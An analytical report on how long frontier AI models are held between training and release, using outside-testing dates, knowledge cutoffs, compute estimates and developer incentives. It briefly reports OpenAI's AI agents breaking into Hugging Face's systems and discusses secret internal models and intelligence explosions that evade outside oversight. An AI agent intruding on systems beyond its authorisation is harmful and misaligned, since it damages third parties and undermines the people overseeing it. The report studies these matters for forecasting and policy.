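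The record is also uneven across companies. miclchen's list includes only tests with a stated or approximate duration, and it has no entries for Meta or xAI. Its only entry for Google DeepMind is Gemini 1.5 Pro, which outside groups tested for "a number of weeks" in early 2024. Nearly everything known about release lags comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose practices may not be typical.

A model's release date can depend on where the user lives. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, examines models that reached the EU and UK late or not at all. When a model reached Europe late, using its American launch as the release date understates how long it was held back from European users.

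### Whether the wait has become shorter

The two models from 2022 waited seven months or more before release, while the lags for 2025 and 2026 run from one week to about a month. These figures can't be fairly compared, because most of the recent lags are measured from a later stage than the 2022 ones. The recent figures are also all minimums, so the actual lags may be longer.

GPT-5.5 is the only recent model whose lag between the end of pretraining and release can be compared with GPT-4's. If GPT-5.5 was the model called Spud, OpenAI released it 30 days after the report that pretraining had finished. Some observers initially thought a month was too short for GPT-5.5 to be Spud. Pretraining may have ended well before the report, but even an extra month would make the lag only two months, compared with seven for GPT-4.

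The dates of outside testing seem to support a decline in OpenAI's wait before release, but the earlier and later dates are not directly comparable. OpenAI began recruiting testers about seven months before releasing GPT-4, and gave them access to GPT-4o about two and a half months before launch. METR had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release, and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, started testing GPT-5.5 three weeks before its release. The GPT-4 and GPT-4o dates mark the start of all OpenAI's outside testing, while the later ones are for single organisations. Other testers may have started earlier. Microsoft's red team, for example, spent several weeks on GPT-5 and may have begun before METR did.

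METR's access to models before release has not steadily shortened. It had access to o1-preview for 9 days, GPT-5 for 28 days and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for about 15 days. UK AISI began work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 7 days before release and on Opus 4.5 11 days before. With so few cases, these differences could easily come from scheduling.

Redwood Research also thinks that companies now release models "fairly quickly" after finishing training and evaluation, largely because of competition. Goldman sees the short interval between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as a sign of fierce competition. But frequent releases don't prove that each model's wait was short. A developer could release a model every seven weeks and still hold each one for six months if it always had three or four finished models waiting.

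Waits have probably shortened since 2022, at least at OpenAI. The best evidence is the Spud report, which depends on a leaked memo and on Spud having become GPT-5.5.

### The safety holds of 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that in August 2026 the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In July, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, its tests suggested that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Fortune (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns, although the company had previously delayed the release of GPT-4.

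OpenAI also delayed the release of Astra. A White House official said that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to do so, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that parts of the model's development and release were delayed by "several weeks".

Holding a finished model for two weeks adds two weeks to the lag between the end of training and release, whereas pausing training for two weeks can delay both dates equally and leave the lag unchanged. OpenAI did some of both with Astra, but neither its August post on pacing nor *Path to Astra* gives the date the model finished training. Its longest hold was on a large reinforcement learning run that restarted on 28 August. That run was for future versions of Astra, so the hold did not lengthen the wait for the version OpenAI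 released.

Astra's wait is known to be at least 27 days, almost the same as GPT-5's 28, and OpenAI reported no comparable deliberate delay for GPT-5. Several weeks of deliberate delay add a lot to a wait of one or two months, but Astra's wait would match GPT-4's seven months only if Astra had finished training by early 2026. That is unlikely, because OpenAI was still pausing some of Astra's training after the July incident.

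OpenAI's safety measures now require a model of this kind to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it internally, according to Astra's system card. If this evaluation delays internal use but not release, the lag between first internal use and release gets shorter, even though the public waits just as long for the finished model.

It is also debatable whether Astra's wait ended on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave the model to a limited set of organisations. Only a small group of testers got its most advanced cybersecurity abilities, so the wait for those abilities continued after launch. Anthropic had earlier restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in a similar way. If staged releases become common, a model will have one lag for selected customers, another for the public and perhaps a third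 for its most dangerous abilities.

### The six-month assumption

A six-month wait before release fits GPT-4 reasonably well and is somewhat short for the first Claude. It is probably too long for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unless Amodei meant the October version. It would fit GPT-5.5 only if pretraining ended around October 2025, five months before the model was reported finished. The minimum waits based on outside testers' access can't settle whether six months is right, because a model that reached testers a week before launch could have been finished for six months.

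For an ordinary release in 2025 or 2026, one to three months between the end of pretraining and release is a better first guess than six. The range is wide because it is based on few cases, and it covers only models that developers went on to release. The delay may be much longer for a model that uses a new training method, as o1 did, or one that is dangerous or expensive to run.

At the recent rate of progress on the ECI, someone who assumes a wait of six months when the true wait is two will overestimate the progress made during the wait by nearly 5 points. That is about twice the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

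## Knowledge cutoffs and computing capacity as outside evidence

The date an outside tester receives a model shows the minimum time the developer held it before release, and the model's knowledge cutoff helps to show the maximum. If the training data covers events up to the end of April, the training on that data cannot have finished before then. Outsiders can estimate a public model's cutoff by asking it questions, even if the developer publishes no date.

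Computing capacity also limits the size of any training run a developer could have completed in secret, because the developer cannot train a model on chips it does not have.

### Measuring a cutoff with questions about the news

Asking a model for its own cutoff is unreliable. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues asked 35 models for theirs. xAI's Grok-4 gave a date about a year before its knowledge ran out. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered September 2021, nearly three years before OpenAI's stated cutoff. Models also misjudge what they know about particular events. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 76% of a controlled set of facts correctly but claimed to know only 38%.

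Pęzik and colleagues therefore built a test that does not rely on a model's self-description. They began with about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from the more widely reported stories. They checked the questions by hand and kept 1,713 that nobody could reliably have answered before the event. They would accept a question about who was shot outside a New York hotel on a given day, but not one about the date of a public holiday.

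The result is about seven questions for each week. Every model answers all of them from memory and is told to write "I don't know" when it does not know the answer. A second model compares each answer with the correct one and awards 0, 1 or 2 points. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human graders (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81 for one and 0.83 for the other).

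The researchers then put the scores in order of event date and look for sudden drops. An algorithm called PELT divides the sequence into stretches with different average scores. It penalises each extra division so that it doesn't treat every week of low scores as a boundary, and the researchers don't have to specify the number of drops in advance. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that a sudden drop is informative because a model's skill at working out an answer changes gradually with the date of the event, whereas memorised answers stop where the training data stop.

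Grok-4 comes close to the ideal case. It averages about 1.7 points for events up to late 2024. Its scores then fall in two steps about six weeks apart, and the share of questions it declines to answer rises from 6.5% to 77%. xAI gives its cutoff as November 2024.

#### Models with several cutoffs

Most of the models, 22 of the 35, show two or more drops. Twelve show one, and a small model that answered almost no questions correctly shows none. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 averages 1.25 points for events before February 2023, 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 for later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such a model may have been pretrained first on data up to early 2023 and later on a smaller amount of newer text.

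The dates of the drops cast some doubt on this explanation. Twelve of the 22 models, from nine companies including Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, have their first drop between 29 January and 26 February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have all closed a training dataset in the same four weeks. A shared cause seems more likely, such as a change in the difficulty of the questions or in the web data that many developers use. The last drop is therefore a better guide than the first to when a model's data end.

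Even the last drop can give a badly wrong cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues list OpenAI's cutoff for gpt-oss-120b as July 2024, but the model's only drop comes ten months earlier, in September 2023. Google states August 2024 for both sizes of Gemma 3 that they tested, but the larger model's scores fall in May 2024 and the smaller one's in January. Meta's stated cutoff for Llama 3.3 70B is December 2023. Pęzik and colleagues place that model's last drop in September 2023, while *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, which tests it on other facts, finds that its accuracy falls to chance after mid-2021.

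In these cases the measured date is too early, which can happen in several ways. Small models retain few facts, so the drop is hard to locate. A developer may also train a model to refuse questions about events after a certain date, even if its data run later. Pęzik and colleagues count refusals separately for this reason.

#### Old text in new data

In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues found another reason a model's knowledge can be older than its stated cutoff. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well various openly documented models predicted the text of each version. The month whose versions a model predicts best is its "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia.

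The RedPajama model had an effective cutoff of mid-2019, although its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched those data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Web pages collected in 2023 contain a lot of old text, and the filters developers use to delete duplicates miss copies that differ only slightly, so the old versions outnumber the new one. The effective cutoff closely matched the stated date only for models whose developers deliberately included the desired copy of Wikipedia three times in the training data.

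The same method worked better on New York Times articles. The models began to predict articles less well in early 2020, when their web data ended. A news article has one date, while a Wikipedia page exists in dozens of versions, so questions about events are better for dating a model. For the same reason, a model that finished training recently can still give out-of-date answers about subjects such as tax law.

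### From a cutoff to a release date

Developers' stated cutoffs are usually more precise than measured ones, but they do not all mean the same thing. Anthropic publishes both a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which a model's knowledge of the world is good, and a "training data cutoff", the date at which the data end. These are January and July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and January and March 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4, the latter according to *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (2026). Training cannot have finished before the training data cutoff.

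OpenAI lists a single knowledge cutoff for each model. Its documentation pages *GPT-5* and *GPT-5.1* both list 30 September 2024, *GPT-5.2* lists 31 August 2025, and *GPT-6 Astra* lists 30 April 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) gives the date GPT-5.1 was released to developers, and LLM Stats gives GPT-5.2's release date.

The time from cutoff to release is the longest a model can have waited after pretraining:

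| Model | Stated end of training data | Release | Longest possible wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | September 2021 | 14 March 2023 | about 18 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 22 May 2025 | under 2 months |
| GPT-5 | 30 September 2024 | 7 August 2025 | about 10 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 29 September 2025 | about 2 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 30 September 2024 | 13 November 2025 | about 13½ months |
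| GPT-5.2 | 31 August 2025 | 11 December 2025 | about 3½ months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | about 4 months |

The time between the end of a model's training and its release can be much shorter than the time between its knowledge cutoff and its release. OpenAI released GPT-4 18 months after its knowledge cutoff but only seven months after training ended, because it was still training the model for most of the first year after the cutoff.

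The figures also depend on the stated cutoff referring to pretraining. A developer can train an already pretrained model further on newer text, and the stated cutoff then reflects that newer text. If OpenAI did this for GPT-5.2, the original pretraining may have ended well before August 2025.

With that reservation, stated cutoffs support the claim that OpenAI's waits have shortened since 2022 more strongly than the Spud report does. The waits for GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra must have been shorter than GPT-4's. Together, the cutoffs and the testers' dates put Astra's wait between 27 days and four months, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's between one week and two months. Both ranges are consistent with a typical wait of one to three months and shorter than the six months commonly assumed.

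The cutoff also helps date the training of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Amodei dated only loosely. Pęzik and colleagues found that the model's knowledge extended to March 2024, and they record Anthropic's stated cutoff as April. Its training therefore cannot have ended in January, and Anthropic probably finished it two or three months before releasing the model in June.

#### What GPT-5.1's cutoff concealed

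When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 13 November 2025, its newest training data were more than 13 months old. Someone who assumed that training ended at the data cutoff could have concluded that OpenAI had over a year of unreleased progress. OpenAI did have a successor nearly ready, and released it as GPT-5.2 four weeks later. But GPT-5.2's training data ran to the end of August, so training on the newest of those data started at most ten and a half weeks before GPT-5.1 came out.

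GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 probably share a cutoff because OpenAI built both on the same pretrained model and changed the post-training. OpenAI could also have kept the same cutoff by pretraining a new model on the old dataset. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems teaches a model little about recent events, so a developer can spend months improving a model without moving its cutoff.

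Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists training data up to January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Opus 4.7 came out first, and outsiders could not tell from its cutoff whether Anthropic had already trained the other two or how much better they would be.

A model's knowledge cutoff is most useful for judging an unreleased successor when the cutoff is recent. *BioStudyBench* (2026) lists the stated cutoffs of eight current models, and the latest is June 2026, for Claude Opus 5.5. Soon after a cutoff, the developer has had little time to pretrain another model on newer data, though it may be training a larger one on the same data. An old cutoff doesn't show whether the developer has since trained a newer model. Outsiders can't check the unreleased model's own cutoff either, because they can't question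 the model and developers normally publish the cutoff only at launch.

### Computing capacity as a ceiling

The amount of computation in a training run is

number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × duration

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that they achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The number of chips has been the fastest-growing factor. Heffernan reports in *The 2030 Compute Landscape* that Epoch AI found the number of chips used in frontier training runs has multiplied by about 1.7 a year, while chip speed has multiplied by about 1.4.

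GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, can serve as an example. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can carry out about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the numerical precision usual for training. With an assumed utilisation of 40%, the low figures give

40,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

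The high figures give 5.7 × 10²⁶, nearly five times as much. The estimate is this uncertain even though the model is public and Epoch AI has studied its likely training site on satellite images.

An outsider can turn the formula into a ceiling by calculating how many chips a suspected model would need. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have taken about 10²⁷ operations to pretrain if OpenAI had kept increasing the size of its models as before. To carry out a run of that size in secret over four months in 2025, OpenAI would have needed about 240,000 H100s at the same utilisation.

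OpenAI probably had enough chips for the secret run. Tangermann's *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad* puts the company's computing capacity that year at 1.9 gigawatts. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's AI chips had the computing power of over 15 million H100s in January 2026 and drew over 10 gigawatts. At that ratio, 1.9 gigawatts would run the equivalent of nearly three million H100s. The true number was probably lower, since older chips do less work per watt and some of a data centre's power goes to cooling. Even if it was only one million, the secret run would have used a quarter of OpenAI's capacity.

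A run ten times larger would have needed 2.4 million H100s for four months, leaving OpenAI with little or nothing to run ChatGPT. This limit on computing capacity could rule out a model of that size in 2025, but not for long. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate of about 20 million AI chips in data centres in August 2026, a number that doubles roughly every nine months.

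#### Counting chips from outside

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of individual sites from satellite images, building permits and company statements. AI chips give off so much heat that their cooling equipment stands outdoors or on the roof, where analysts can count the units and measure their fans to estimate how much power the site can use. Jacobs notes in *A new map reveals the true scale* that this power estimate can be off by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn. PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI*, a Polish article on the same project, reports that Epoch AI is 80% confident that a site's true capacity lies between 66% and 150% of its estimate.

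These sites are large. Jacobs gives 691 megawatts for Meta's Prometheus complex in Ohio. Jacobs also reports that Epoch AI cited Musk as saying that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were operational at xAI's Colossus 2, near Memphis.

Coverage is a bigger problem than accuracy. PurePC reports that the 13 American sites on Epoch AI's first map held the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s, roughly 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide by November 2025. (Jacobs says the map misses 15%, but 2.5 million out of about 15 million worldwide supports PurePC's version.) Epoch AI also acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who is using it. Cloud companies rent the same buildings to several customers, and AI developers rent from several cloud companies.

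A developer can train a single model across several sites, so its largest site does not set the limit. In remarks quoted in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that no single cluster had enough computing power to train that model, so OpenAI had to spread the work over several. An outsider therefore has to estimate the developer's total capacity, including sites that nobody has linked to it.

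#### What the chips are doing

A developer can never use all its computing capacity for one training run, because it also has to serve users and run experiments. Heffernan expects running finished models to take about two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026. But Epoch AI concludes from media reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to final training runs or serving users.

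OpenAI could have paid for a second pretraining run the size of GPT-4.5's without outsiders noticing the difference in its spending. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. It uses $200 million as a round figure for pretraining GPT-4.5, and suggests in a note that the cost may have been closer to $500 million, which is between 4% and 10% of the 2024 total. The totals come from leaked projections, which makes an extra run even harder to detect.

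But a large research budget is not evidence of a hidden model either, because most experiments are smaller runs that test an idea before a developer commits to it. These runs may improve the next model, but they do not produce a finished one.

### A better model from a smaller run

A limit on computation limits capability only if better models need larger training runs, and GPT-5 casts doubt on that assumption. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI probably used less computation for GPT-5's final training than for GPT-4.5's, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as programming and searching the web.

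Epoch AI attributes this to post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made extra post-training much more valuable. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer could cut pretraining tenfold and reach the same performance. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on the new post-training achieves the same performance as spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training under the old methods.

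OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too many experiments and too much time while rivals were gaining ground, so OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5 did, if experiments are included.

The size of a lab's training runs is not a reliable guide to how capable its models are. If an outsider had proved in spring 2025 that OpenAI lacked the chips for any run larger than GPT-4.5's, they might naturally have concluded that OpenAI could not have a much better model by summer, and GPT-5 would have proved them wrong. Evidence of a large run can also mislead. Proof of a huge secret run in 2024 would have pointed to GPT-4.5, a model that disappointed OpenAI. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI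 considered it worse at programming than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

The ceiling may become more informative. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that developers were increasing post-training so quickly that it would soon cost about as much as pretraining, and that further gains would then require larger runs overall again. It therefore expected GPT-6 to use more computation than GPT-4.5.

The comparison also depends on what counts as part of a run. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the large model's computation should count towards the small one's total. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5.5's training data include material generated by other models, but doesn't name them. If one of those models were larger and unreleased, an estimate of Sonnet 5.5's own training run would leave that model out.

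## Why developers release or hold back a finished model

OpenAI had enough chips in 2025 to train a large model in secret, but it had reason to keep such a model private only if that was worth more than selling it. Incentives therefore affect how likely a developer is to hide a finished model, and what we can infer from a long period without a release depends heavily on that likelihood.

### What a developer gains by releasing

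A model that nobody outside the company can use brings in no sales. OpenAI says its income grows with use, because advertising supports free access and customers on subscriptions or usage-based plans can spend more as they find more to do. People on individual ChatGPT plans sent roughly 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month. Delaying a release therefore postpones that growth as well as the first sales. The company also has large training costs to recover. Axios reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, in its largest training run so far.

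Investors add to the pressure to release models. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, quote a startup founder who thinks people overrate the chance of secret models. The founder argued that holding a model back is expensive because the labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show investors growing revenue. Public products also help with recruitment. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 forum post, points out that skilled people can earn a good salary in many places and working on something well known carries status.

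A model's time as the best one available is short. Between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026, 17 models led Epoch AI's index. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. A developer that held back a leading model for that long could easily miss the whole period when the model would have been the best on sale.

The median somewhat overstates the pressure, because a developer's new model can take the lead from its own earlier one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it, and o1 led for another 98, so OpenAI led for more than six months without a break. Epoch AI also counts any increase in score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error. It says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only significant changes.

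### What a developer gains by waiting

Chips that serve customers cannot run experiments at the same time. One former employee of a frontier developer told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. According to *Living One Model Ahead*, a newsletter article (Liberty, 2026), the median OpenAI researcher was already using more than $600 of AI a day in August 2026, at the prices customers pay. At that rate, 250 working days of use would come to more than $150,000.

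Releasing a model also helps rivals. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from mid-2026, describes two ways this happens: other companies can use the model in their own research, and they can train their models on its outputs. Both reduce the leader's advantage. But some rivals also pay large sums for access. Liberty cites a report that Meta, which builds its own models, spends billions of dollars a year on Anthropic's Claude.

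A developer can try to earn revenue from a model without letting rivals benefit from it. AI Futures Notes reports that Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research. If such blocks work, a company can sell a model to the public while keeping the model's most strategically valuable ability for internal use.

Safety concerns can also lead developers to release a model but withhold some of its abilities, as happened with Astra's hacking abilities. InfoQ (2026) reports that Astra, tested without the public version's safeguards, found and used two previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Developers have withheld whole models for the same reason, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

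Fear of theft is a weaker reason to keep a model private than it seems, because unreleased models are the more attractive target. Delaney and Acharya argue in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) that a foreign government trying to reach the frontier would have to steal models before release, since waiting for the public version would leave it months behind. Unreleased models are also not especially safe inside the company. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

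Delaney and Acharya put more weight on the research advantage a company gains by keeping a model to itself. As AI systems take over more of the work of engineers and researchers, a company has less reason to sell competitors the same help. They mention Gemini for Google, a programming assistant that only Google's staff can use, but it is a poor example of a hidden lead. Google trained it on proprietary data, so it may be most useful to Google's own engineers and is not necessarily better in general than what Google sells.

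#### Sottiaux on Astra

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming tool Codex, wrote on 5 September 2026, two days after Astra's release began, that the model was probably "our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". In the post, which Liberty reproduces, he said productivity had risen so much that OpenAI had brought some plans forward by six months, from the middle of 2027 to its DevDay conference.

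The six months refer to the schedule for some of OpenAI's plans, not to how far ahead its models were. Sottiaux gave no measure of productivity and did not say how long his colleagues had been using Astra. He was also praising a product in its launch week. Plans can move for other reasons, such as a cautious original estimate.

If his post is accurate, OpenAI believed that being the only company with Astra gave it a large advantage, but gave that advantage up. It evidently expected to gain more by selling Astra than by keeping it private, or feared what would happen if it waited.

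### How distillation pays for a model that is never sold

A developer can earn money from its strongest model without selling it. It can use distillation to train a smaller model that learns from the strong one, and sell the smaller model.

The developer gives the large model, the "teacher", many questions and tasks. It keeps the good answers, often with the reasoning that led to them, and trains the smaller "student" to reproduce them. A developer that owns the teacher can also record the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next word, which teaches the student more than the finished text alone. The student performs fewer calculations for each word it produces, so it is cheaper and usually faster to run. It is normally less capable than the teacher, by an amount that varies by task.

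Rivals can do much the same from outside by paying for a model's answers and training on them, though they usually see only the finished text. One PhD student in the interview study expected developers to respond by distilling the large model into their own cheaper models and not releasing the large one, because it is uneconomical to run and "risks distillation".

The economics are easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a developer has chips that cost $100 million a month to run and wants to use them to serve customers. AI companies charge by the token, a word or part of a word. All the figures in this table are illustrative:

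| Illustrative figures | Large model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost per million tokens | $25 | $2.50 |
| Price per million tokens | $50 | $10 |
| Tokens the chips can serve in a month | 4 trillion | 40 trillion |
| Monthly revenue | $200 million | $400 million |
| Monthly revenue minus computing cost | $100 million | $300 million |

Only the $50 price in the example matches a real figure. Willison gives it as the rate for text that Astra produces, the same rate as for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. The example leaves out the lower charge for text that customers send in.

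The large model earns the developer $25 per million tokens and the distilled model earns $7.50, but the distilled model earns more from the same number of scarce chips. If generating a trillion tokens of training examples with the large model costs $25 million, and training the distilled model costs another $25 million, the extra earnings cover both in about a week.

The result depends on demand, because customers would have to want ten times as many tokens to use all the chips. At about 13 trillion tokens a month, the distilled model earns the same $100 million as the large one with a third of the chips, and the developer can use the rest for research. If demand is lower, the large model earns more, provided customers will pay $50.

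Distillation lets a developer keep its best model private without giving up most of the income from it. It also limits the private model's lead, since the public model has learned from it. The lead is roughly whatever the public model failed to learn, and it will be larger if the developer keeps improving the private model afterwards. People have claimed that Anthropic used an unreleased model, Claude 3.5 Opus, in this way.

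Astra does not fit the pattern well. OpenAI put Astra, the product of its largest training run, on sale within months, at a price similar to its rival's. The pattern could still hold if customers receive a distilled version under the same name, but outsiders can't easily check this.

### What AI researchers expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 about AI systems that can do AI research. Among other things, they asked whether companies that built AI capable of significantly speeding up AI research would release it or keep it internal. Seven of the interviewees worked at frontier developers, four had done so earlier, nine were academics, and the rest worked in other companies or nonprofits.

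Twenty of the 25 gave a clear answer. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, and four expected them to release the models publicly. The other six gave mixed answers, and three of those thought it would depend on the company.

| Reasons to keep the model internal | Interviews | Reasons to release it | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving a competitive advantage | 12 | Financial pressure | 10 |
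| Limited computing capacity | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Security, or fear that capabilities will spread | 6 | Business model and culture | 6 |
| | | Value of outside uses | 4 |
| | | Secrets would leak anyway | 3 |

The numbers show how many interviews a reason came up in, not how many people found it decisive. One researcher at a frontier developer said AI companies have "vast incentives" to trade with the rest of the world, because they know far less than their customers about every field except AI.

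The study is much more useful for the reasons its participants gave than as a forecast. The researchers invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They found seven of these through publications on self-improving AI and related subjects, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who accept such an invitation may think about secret AI research more than most of their colleagues. Only 20 participants gave clear answers, so each answer counts for five percentage points.

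The classification adds more uncertainty. Anthropic's Claude sorted participants into the internal, public and mixed groups from their transcripts, and the first author alone identified the recurring arguments, so nobody measured whether a second reader would agree. The abstract reports that 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced programming or research systems for internal use. This higher figure must come from a separate count, because the internal and mixed groups together contain only 16 people.

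Participants may also have pictured different kinds of systems when they predicted what companies would do. Field and colleagues asked about AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to the development of frontier models. OpenAI released Astra, which probably meets that broad definition if Sottiaux's account is even roughly right. Participants who expected internal use may have had a much more autonomous system in mind, and the prediction for that kind of system has not yet been settled.

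### Whether competition keeps the gap small

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* concedes that AI companies have rarely had internal models much better than their public ones, then discusses why this might change. The post is about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass people in every important field.

A commenter on the post doubts that companies could or would do this in secret. A cheap model can do much of the work that an expensive one can, so strong competition lowers the value of being slightly ahead. If the best private model is only a little better than what rivals sell, its owner gives up real income for a small advantage. The commenter considers the record so far good evidence against secrecy but allows that it could change quickly.

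In reply, the post argues that the reasons for openness would weaken. A company that used AI systems as researchers would need to hire fewer people, so fewer people would know the secret. It could fund itself by selling weaker or distilled models, or by giving selected customers, such as quantitative trading firms, limited access to better ones. The post guesses that an intelligence explosion might cost $10 billion to $100 billion, based on a very rough extrapolation with a range of $70 million to $2 trillion, and notes that OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. It still considers a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely", partly because large data centres are visible and employees may talk.

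Much of the disagreement is about how secure the leader's position is. A developer can wait six months and still be first if it is a year ahead, but not if it is seven weeks ahead. But a developer cannot see its rivals' unreleased models any better than outsiders can see its own, so it may know that it is ahead of every public model without knowing whether a competitor will release something better next week. This uncertainty should make even a confident leader reluctant to wait, unless it has good information about its rivals.

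#### When AI speeds up the research

The capability gap can widen even if no developer waits longer to release a model. In the comments, the post's author argues that if companies keep releasing models at the same intervals while progress accelerates, outsiders will see bigger jumps, though progress inside the companies remains smooth. At the recent rate of 14 ECI points a year, a two-month wait produces a gap of about 2.3 points; at twice that rate, the gap is about 4.7 points. A commenter replies that a gradual and predictable acceleration might not feel abrupt, and that higher ability often brings diminishing returns in usefulness.

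Keeping a model for its own use can also increase the leader's advantage over its competitors. Liberty asks whether a private lead compounds faster than the capabilities behind it spread to rivals. If each unreleased model helps build the next, releasing the first does not let rivals catch up, because the leader is already using the second.

The leader's advantage from a private model depends on how much more that model speeds up research than the public models its rivals can use. Suppose, for illustration, that the private model makes the leader's research 50% faster, while the best public model makes its rivals' research 30% faster. The leader then gains 20% of the normal rate of progress, or 2.8 points a year. If rivals had no comparable model, it would gain 50%, or 7 points a year. A leader that sells each model soon after building it therefore gives up much of its advantage, even if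 it always has a newer one.

AI Futures Notes favours release even though it speeds up rivals, which the post calls plausibly the biggest drawback. It argues that a wide gap between internal and public models leaves the public and governments less able to understand what AI can do, and concentrates power in the company with the best model. The post therefore recommends against delaying release unless the developer also slows development and internal use. This argument is about what developers should do, and gives them no commercial reason to do it. The post also warns that rules which apply only to public release could widen the gap.

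### What each incentive predicts

The incentives lead to different kinds of gap, so later observations can count against them separately:

| Incentive | Expected capability gap | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue and competition | Small, lasting about as long as testing and launch preparations | A developer keeps a finished, saleable model private while rivals overtake its products |
| Serving cost | The largest model stays private, and the gap is what distillation loses | The developer promptly sells its largest model at full strength |
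| Fear of helping rivals | Widest in AI research and other abilities that rivals could copy | Rivals get unrestricted access soon after internal use begins |
| Safety | Wide in dangerous abilities such as hacking, small elsewhere if the developer can restrict them separately | The public version is just as far behind on harmless tasks |
| Research advantage of sole use | Grows as AI does more of the developer's research | Waits stay short even as internal research use rises |

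Astra's wait of between 27 days and four months and its price both fit the first row. The price suggests that OpenAI could serve the model at a cost customers would accept. The restrictions on hacking fit the fourth row. Astra is evidence against the last row, at least for OpenAI in 2026, because the company was using AI heavily in its research and still released its best product. One release cannot show what OpenAI would do with a model that could run most of its research alone.

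A long delay before release is harder to interpret. AI Futures Notes says that Anthropic first deployed Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had still not released it to the public four months later. Anthropic's stated concern was safety, but a company that withholds a model to prevent misuse can keep using it for research, and it saves the chips that customers would have needed. Withholding a model can therefore serve several aims at once, and the length of the delay does not show which one led to the decision.

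## Rumours and insider statements, and how they turned out

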